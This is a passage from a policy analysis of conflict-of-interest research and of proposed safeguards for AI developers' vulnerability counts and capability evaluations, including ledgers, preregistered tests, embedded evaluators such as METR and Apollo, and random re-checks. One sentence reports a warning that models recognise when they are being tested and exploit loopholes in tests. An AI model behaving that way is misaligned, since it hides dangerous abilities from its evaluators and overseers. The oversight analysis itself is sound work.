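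Neither study was an experiment, and investors who pay for ratings have interests of their own. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge for ratings upfront. That makes it harder for an issuer to withhold payment over a bad rating, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency.

### Declaring a conflict

The most common and cheapest remedy is for the assessor to tell everyone about the conflict. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that this can make advice worse.

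In their experiment, students estimated the value of coins in six jars, which they saw only briefly from about three feet away. Other students examined the jars closely and advised them. The estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers did too, while others earned more if the estimate was too high. In half of those conflicted cases, roughly, a note told the estimator how the adviser was paid. The jars held $18.16 on average, and Cain gives these results for the 147 participants:

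| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus adviser's own estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled advisers' exaggeration. Estimators discounted the advice more, but only by about $2.50, while the advice rose by $4. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say and because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

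The result is less certain for the estimators than for the advisers. The fall in estimators' earnings was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People also tended to underestimate the jars, so some inflated advice was accidentally closer to the truth. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated house prices. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested about $236,000 when nobody disclosed the conflict and $255,000 when they had to disclose it themselves. Cain reports that the effects on earnings were similar to those in the first experiment.

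A vague warning may have no effect. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who "may have been trying" to sway them, and others read a more specific warning. Neither warning made a significant difference. This is some reason to doubt the value of disclaimers like the one from CTS Labs, which said that it "may have" an economic interest in AMD's shares.

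Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments showing that people could trust advice less after a disclosure and yet feel more obliged to follow it, because refusing would hurt the adviser's interests. This pressure seems more likely in a doctor's office than when a company reads a report online.

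Experiments on disclosure have had mixed results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that disclosure helped in some of them, but argue that those experiments often made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. Cain has his own earlier findings to defend, but the argument is reasonable. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a later version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They warn that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

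Giving people something to compare the advice with seems more promising. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. Disclosure may also help journalists and competitors, who have the time and skill to check a suspicious claim. The coin-jar and house-price experiments included nobody in that role.

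### Which remedies have the best evidence

The table ranks the remedies by how well the evidence shows that they work, starting with the strongest.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, pay from a common fund, and re-checks | Randomised trial in 473 real plants | Tested as a package, for two years |
| Liability for inadequate service | Randomised laboratory experiment | Perfect enforcement |
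| Advance registration | Comparison of 55 trials before and after 2000 | Much else changed |
| Separating analysts from bankers | Comparisons before and after the settlement | Ratings became less informative overall |
| Limits on auditors' consulting; upfront fees for ratings | Studies of the conflict more than of the remedy | Clients still choose their assessor |
| Declaring the conflict | Several laboratory experiments | Mixed results, including more biased advice |

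Whether liability or registration should rank higher is debatable. The liability experiment was randomised, but it involved students and small sums. The evidence on registration comes from experienced researchers running expensive trials, and registration is much easier to enforce than a perfect guarantee.

The best-supported remedy, assigning auditors to companies, needs someone with the power to impose it. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked losing its water and electricity, so it could not simply refuse the auditor it was assigned.

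## Which safeguards would keep AI developers' reports honest?

No authority can yet assign auditors to AI developers the way Gujarat's regulator assigned them to factories. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards for what evaluators working inside a developer should see, or how they should report it. The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary. Most of the safeguards below are therefore ones that a developer could adopt by itself or that large customers could demand. Proposals without a named source are new suggestions that nobody has tried on AI developers.

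### Counts for every stage

A developer that publishes vulnerability totals could keep a public ledger showing how many findings entered and passed each stage, from candidate to patch. Each entry would show when it appeared and who checked it. The developer would add dated corrections instead of overwriting old figures. Readers could then tell if the developer had taken its headline figure from whichever stage looked best.

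Anthropic already publishes most of this, but a fuller record of corrections would help. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) compares the dashboard on two dates. By 26 August, outside firms had reviewed 5,008 findings and confirmed 4,576, leaving 432 unconfirmed. By 2 November, they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, leaving 367. The number of unconfirmed findings fell by 65 even though the firms had reviewed over a thousand more. Anthropic may have removed some duplicates from the totals, or the firms may have changed their minds about some findings. Without such revisions, the true-positive rate for November would have been at most about 93.3%, instead of 94.2%. The difference is small and may be proper, but a dated log of corrections would explain it.

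Someone outside the company needs to record when findings become public. Garrity noted in September that Anthropic had updated its ledger only twice, in bulk, and that the "reveal" date beside a finding was not the day the public could first read it. An independent archive could keep this record by copying the ledger every night, at very little cost.

The main drawback for the developer is embarrassment, as Anthropic has found. A developer could also game the ledger by stretching its definitions, for instance by counting duplicates as real. Shared definitions would help, as would a rule that any headline total appear next to the number of distinct flaws outsiders have confirmed. The same rule would improve claims about a company's own systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced the fixes in late November.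 Readers could judge that total better if they knew how many of the issues an attacker could have used.

### A deadline for hashes

A developer that posts hashes of its reports could later reveal only the ones that turned out well. To prevent this, it could promise to publish each report within 90 days of sending it to the maintainer, or withdraw it and give a reason, such as "duplicate" or "false alarm".

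Ninety days would fit Anthropic's own rules from 2027, when the usual waits for a flaw below high severity will total 89 days, including an extension. Anthropic announced the shorter deadlines on 16 November in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). It shortened them because AI makes others more likely to find the same flaw, as Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. A long silence therefore protects users less than it used to.

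Some flaws will still be unpatched and dangerous on day 90. A public body such as CERT/CC, rather than the developer, could decide whether to allow more time. Because any edit to a report produces a new hash, a developer might also try to restart the 90 days by editing the report. The edited version should therefore keep the original date.

It is harder to stop a developer from posting hashes only for its best findings. One answer is to commit to the whole list of candidates at once. The developer would number its candidates and build a Merkle tree by hashing each one, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one string remained. For 37,966 candidates, this would take 16 rounds of pairing. The developer would publish the final string and the length of the list every month. An auditor could then pick numbers at random, using a public lottery draw held after the string was published,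 and ask to see those reports in confidence. To prove that a report was on the list when the string was published, the developer would need only the report and 16 other strings.

The developer could still leave bad candidates off the list. But if it could only announce totals for candidates on the list, leaving them off would lower those totals.

### Severity ratings from outsiders

The May figure of 6,202 serious open-source flaws came from Claude's own ratings and was about twice as many as maintainers would probably have accepted. A stricter rule would let a developer count a finding as high or critical in a headline only after a maintainer or an outside firm had rated it. The developer could still publish the model's ratings, labeled as such, with the CVSS details behind them so that others could see where any disagreement began.

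This would slow announcements, because people rate flaws much more slowly than models find them. Rating only a random sample would avoid most of the delay. In May, people had not yet assessed about 4,450 of the apparently serious flaws, so the total could have been anywhere from about 1,100, if none of those were truly serious, to about 5,500, if all of them were. If outsiders had rated 200 of the 4,450, chosen at random, and confirmed 125 as high or critical, the true total would very probably have been between 3,570 and 4,170. At an assumed $1,000 per rating, the sample would have cost $200,000.

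A developer could hire lenient raters, or bias them by showing them the model's rating first. Raters should therefore not see the model's rating before giving their own, and a second firm should repeat some of the work. Maintainers may have the opposite bias. Publishing their ratings alongside the raters' is better than averaging the two, because readers could see from a large gap that the severity of these flaws is disputed.

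### Tests fixed in advance

A developer could file a test plan with an outside body before testing a new model. The plan would list the tasks, the harness, the number of attempts, the spending limit and the score that would count as dangerous. The developer would later publish the results of every test in the plan. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial. This would make it harder for developers to report only the most impressive test, or to move a danger threshold after seeing the score.

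METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's testing of the open-weight model gpt-oss and found that the company had not published clear criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process" that considered test results, possible threats and available safeguards (METR, 2025). Such judgement may be unavoidable, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company applies the same standard to each model.

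The plan should also include an older model from the same developer and a public model from a rival, both run in the same harness as the new model. Suppose the old model solves 20 of 100 tasks in last year's harness and 35 in this year's, and the new model solves 50 and 70, respectively. An announcement that compared 20 with 70 would credit the new model with a gain of 50 tasks, but its gain is 30 tasks in last year's harness and 35 in this year's.

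Baselines are cheap to run. The AI Security Institute's successful attacks on its hardest simulated network typically cost up to $429 each, so ten attempts with each of three older models might cost about $13,000. Designing good tests costs far more, but developers could share that expense. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that developers give their internal tests to third parties, who would run them and publish the results while keeping the tests private. Until such organisations exist, the paper suggests that developers agree on how to run public benchmarks and sign a joint report covering current and retired models. It cites Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997 and in which manufacturers take part voluntarily.

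A developer could practise on the tests before depositing its plan, or give the older models poor instructions so that the new one looked better. An outside tester using private tasks could prevent both. But fixed tests cannot replace open-ended investigation. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed even if everyone followed the plan.

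### The draft scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale also measures danger against a baseline. According to Riegler and colleagues, it scores a jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of task it helps with, how easily attackers could turn it into a weapon, and how easily they could discover it. A jailbreak scores zero if it adds nothing to what a public tool can do in an equivalent harness without extra expert help.

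Without those two conditions, a developer could dismiss a jailbreak because an expert had got the same result from a rival's public model after a week of trying. Anthropic is drafting the scale with its own partners and would benefit from low scores for jailbreaks of its own models, so outsiders should do the scoring. They could also give a second score against a fixed set of older public models, such as those available in June 2026, which would not fall simply because public models had improved.

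Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever controls the whole system should have to assess its danger, including a company that builds a harness around someone else's model. A rule for AI developers alone would leave a gap, since a security firm can assemble a powerful attack system without training a model.

### Declaring interests and separating research from sales

A developer could state beside each offensive finding which of its products the finding helps to sell, when those products launched, what the developer gave the partners who supplied the data, and which of those partners have invested in the company. This would take almost no effort, but the experiments on disclosure give little reason to expect a large effect, especially if the statement is vague. The statement should therefore have a few fixed fields for names and sums of money. Its main readers would be journalists, rivals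 and professional buyers, who can act on it. Keeping the fields few would also make it harder for companies to bury the important facts in boilerplate, which they would be tempted to do.

A stronger safeguard is to separate research from sales. Researchers' bonuses would not depend on sales, and sales staff would not see or edit findings before publication. Banks adopted similar rules for their share analysts, with some success. A company could still get around this separation by hiring researchers who already know which findings it wants, though that is slower and less reliable than having the sales department instruct them.

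A compulsory gap of perhaps 30 days between a finding and a product launch is harder to defend. Project Glasswing gave defenders a capable tool on the day of the warning, and a month's delay could have left important software exposed. The gap should therefore apply only to advertising and general sale, not to access for maintainers or essential services. Even then, a developer that launches something every few weeks could claim that a finding was unrelated to its latest launch. Investors would also still react to a finding within hours. Forbidding executives to sell shares for a month after a major finding would more directly reduce the temptation to use it to raise the share price.

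### The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, both companies began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. This is the closest existing equivalent to an audit of an AI developer, although the first published assessments cover dangers other than hacking.

METR's terms at Anthropic have improved. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It did not use that right or remove anything, and its comments led only to minor changes. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving a METR team access much like an employee's. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still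 require them to remove certain sensitive details.

The team published its first results on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but publicly disagreed about the company's early-warning threshold, which it thought the models had plausibly already crossed. A companion report estimated how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for that estimate.

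On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information and delay publication. The table compares the terms of three arrangements.

| Evaluator | Size and length | What the developer may withhold | What the evaluator may disclose about that |
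|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About two and a half full-time staff, 11 weeks | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether METR's findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

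Two of the terms for OpenAI's assessors could keep much of what they learn from the public. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will test at least one internal-only model but cannot publish their findings about it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the company's management will see what the public cannot.

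The pilots fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the "employee level" access he offered with the much more restrictive programme that followed, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint but is glad the pilots are happening. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than assessment, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

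Both companies had pushed for more control. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes talks in which they worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to bar evaluators from assessing two developers at once. This would protect secrets, but it would also prevent the comparisons between models that buyers most need and developers have most reason to distort.

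Critics also doubt the evaluators' independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares an office building with employees of AI developers. Gyges wrote before METR's November review, which shows that an evaluator with friends at a company can still contradict it. But the criticism about authority still applies, because Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time.

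### A common fund and random re-checks

The experiment in Gujarat suggests how to give evaluators more authority. Developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would assign evaluators at random, pay them a flat fee and send a second team to repeat some checks without warning. An evaluator would then have no reason to please the company it was checking by accepting overstated or understated findings.

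In September, Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly but thinks pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest business user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has two reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. By contrast, METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI beyond computing and equipment.

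A fund for checking hacking claims could be small. Five percent of what Anthropic alone expects to invest would be $10 million a year. At the assumed $1,000 per check, that would pay for 10,000 checks, more than outside firms have completed for Anthropic's dashboard so far. Far fewer checks would be enough to deter serious cheating. If one entry in ten were false, 50 random checks would have about a 99.5% chance of catching at least one false entry.

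The fund would need someone to run it. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, it suggested that "an independent, third-party body" of companies and public agencies might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects. Anthropic had shared defensive work in mind rather than audits of its own claims, but the same body could do both. If the body's budget grew with public alarm about AI attacks, however, it would have a conflict of interest much like the developers' own. A separate audit budget, fixed several years in advance, would be safer.

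There are also few evaluators who can assess frontier models. If only five organisations can do the work, and three already depend on a developer for access or friendship, assigning them at random achieves less than it did in Gujarat. But hundreds of security firms can check whether a reported flaw is real, so random re-checks could start with vulnerability counts and move to model capability later. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said in October that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

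### A duty to report unwelcome results

None of the safeguards so far would catch a developer that stays silent about a dangerous ability, because outsiders can't discount a result they have never heard of. A law could require developers to tell a government body, within perhaps 14 days, about every hacking test above an agreed level of difficulty, including tests on models that only their own staff use. A public summary would follow once publication was safe. This would close the gap left by Transluce's agreement, under which the public learns nothing about internal-only models.

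A developer could respond to the law by not running the test, or by running it badly, for example with a weak harness or a low spending limit. The law would therefore have to require a minimum set of tests and let the government repeat some of them. OpenAI has already arranged for other organisations to evaluate a model before its release, in the case of GPT-5, and those evaluations covered offensive hacking. The law should also protect employees who report results that the company has hidden.

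The strongest argument against the duty is the suspension of June 2026. If a government can switch off a model within hours, developers will hesitate to tell it anything alarming. A safe harbour would reduce this fear. A developer that reported a result promptly and in good faith would be entitled to see the government's evidence and to have, say, ten days to fix the problem before any restriction, except in an emergency. A government could abuse the emergency exception, so the protection would depend on how well the courts enforced it.

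### The May headline, rewritten

In May 2026, Anthropic announced that its Glasswing partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. The table shows that claim in the proposed format. Empty cells mark fields that seem to have no public figure.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | More than 10,000 high or critical flaws |
| Found by | Glasswing partners, using Mythos Preview |
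| First and last day of the search | |
| Partners asked, and partners that answered | |
| Candidates before anyone checked them | |
| Candidates that people checked | |
| False alarms and duplicates removed | |
| Who rated severity | |
| Rated high or critical by someone other than the finder or the model | |
| Patched | |
| Totals that partners have published themselves | Cloudflare: about 400 serious flaws among 2,000 bugs. Mozilla: 271 vulnerabilities |
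| Result with an older model | Firefox only: less than a tenth as many, in an earlier version |
| Products that the claim helps to sell | Claude Security, in public beta from 30 April; Mythos Preview, at $25 and $125 per million tokens after free credits |
| What partners received | A share of up to $100 million in credits |
| Partners with other interests | Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Mythos Preview through their cloud services; Amazon has also invested in Anthropic |
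| Corrections | |

A headline that followed the same rules might read: "Partners report more than 10,000 high or critical flaws, of which outsiders have confirmed ___ and software makers have patched ___." This version is less striking than the original, and the company would probably dislike the blanks.

The blanks do not suggest that the total was wrong, but readers had to trust Anthropic for most of it. The two partners' published counts would account for less than 7% of that total even if all of Mozilla's flaws were serious. Anthropic filled in most of the same fields for its own open-source scans that month, which shows that the format is practical. Partners may not want the public to know how many flaws each of them had, but Anthropic could have published combined figures that identified nobody. It could also have given the date the search began. Some partners had been using the model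 for several weeks before the April launch, and a total is less informative if readers do not know how long it took to reach.

### Attackers, maintainers and the temptation to say less

A public ledger could show attackers where to look. If a small library has three critical flaws awaiting a fix, an attacker with a capable model needs little more than the library's name. The ledger should leave out the names of small projects until they have a patch, since totals by stage and severity are enough to check most headlines. Auditors do need the full reports, which makes them targets too. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from the spring. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated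 both incidents as near misses. Auditors could reduce the risk by reading unpatched reports only on the developer's own machines, much as Transluce will use devices provided by OpenAI.

Maintainers have good reason to fear more paperwork. By November Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to 680 open-source projects, an average of about seven and a half each, and VulnCheck complains that Anthropic's free scanner shifts the work of checking onto maintainers. Requiring volunteers to rate every finding would be unfair and would probably fail. A random sample of 200 would involve fewer than a third of those projects, and the common fund could pay maintainers for their time. Developers could also remove duplicates before sending reports, which would save maintainers more work than any of these safeguards would create.

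Strict rules might persuade developers to publish less. Anthropic's critics got most of their material from Anthropic, and a rival could reasonably conclude that it is better to say nothing. This danger is the main reason to avoid punishing honest corrections. It is also a reason to apply the format to any developer that uses a vulnerability total or a hacking score to sell something, including one that offers no details. Applying it only to companies that already publish detailed counts would penalise openness. Small firms with a few dozen findings a year could be exempt, since outsiders can check their claims one at a time.

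Large customers could enforce much of this without a law. A bank or government department that spends millions on scans could refuse to consider any total reported without its denominators.

### Who could run them, and where to start

| Safeguard | Who could run it | Nearest existing arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger of every stage | The developer, with an independent archive | Anthropic's dashboard and ledger |
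| Tests fixed in advance, with baselines | A government institute or a third-party test runner | The AI Security Institute's simulated networks |
| Outside severity ratings | Maintainers and security firms | Outside review of some of Anthropic's findings |
| Deadline for hashes | The developer, with CERT/CC deciding on extensions | Anthropic's hashes and disclosure deadlines |
| Statement of interests | The developer, at the insistence of customers and editors | Financial disclosures in medical journals |
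| Research separate from sales | The developer's board | Rules for bank analysts |
| Assigned evaluators and random re-checks | An independent body with a common fund | METR at Anthropic, and OpenAI's pilots |
| Duty to report unwelcome results | Legislators and a government testing centre | Reports to the EU's AI Office |

Developers should start with the ledger, the baselines and the random re-checks. The ledger comes first because it takes few resources, developers can keep it without anyone's permission, and auditors can draw samples from it. OpenAI has more to do than Anthropic because it doesn't publish a comparable breakdown for Codex Security. Anthropic mainly needs to extend its breakdown to its partners' findings.

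Developers have the most reason to exaggerate how far their model is ahead of the rest, and baselines address that claim. Random re-checks have the best evidence behind them and would also measure severity, so a separate system of outside ratings could wait. The duty to report may matter most in the long run because understatement is so hard to detect, but it needs legislation and a safe harbour that developers trust.

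The re-checks could begin before a permanent body exists. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each pay a year's contribution into an account that none of them controls. They could then ask CERT/CC to select the first 200 findings to re-check and the firms that will check them.
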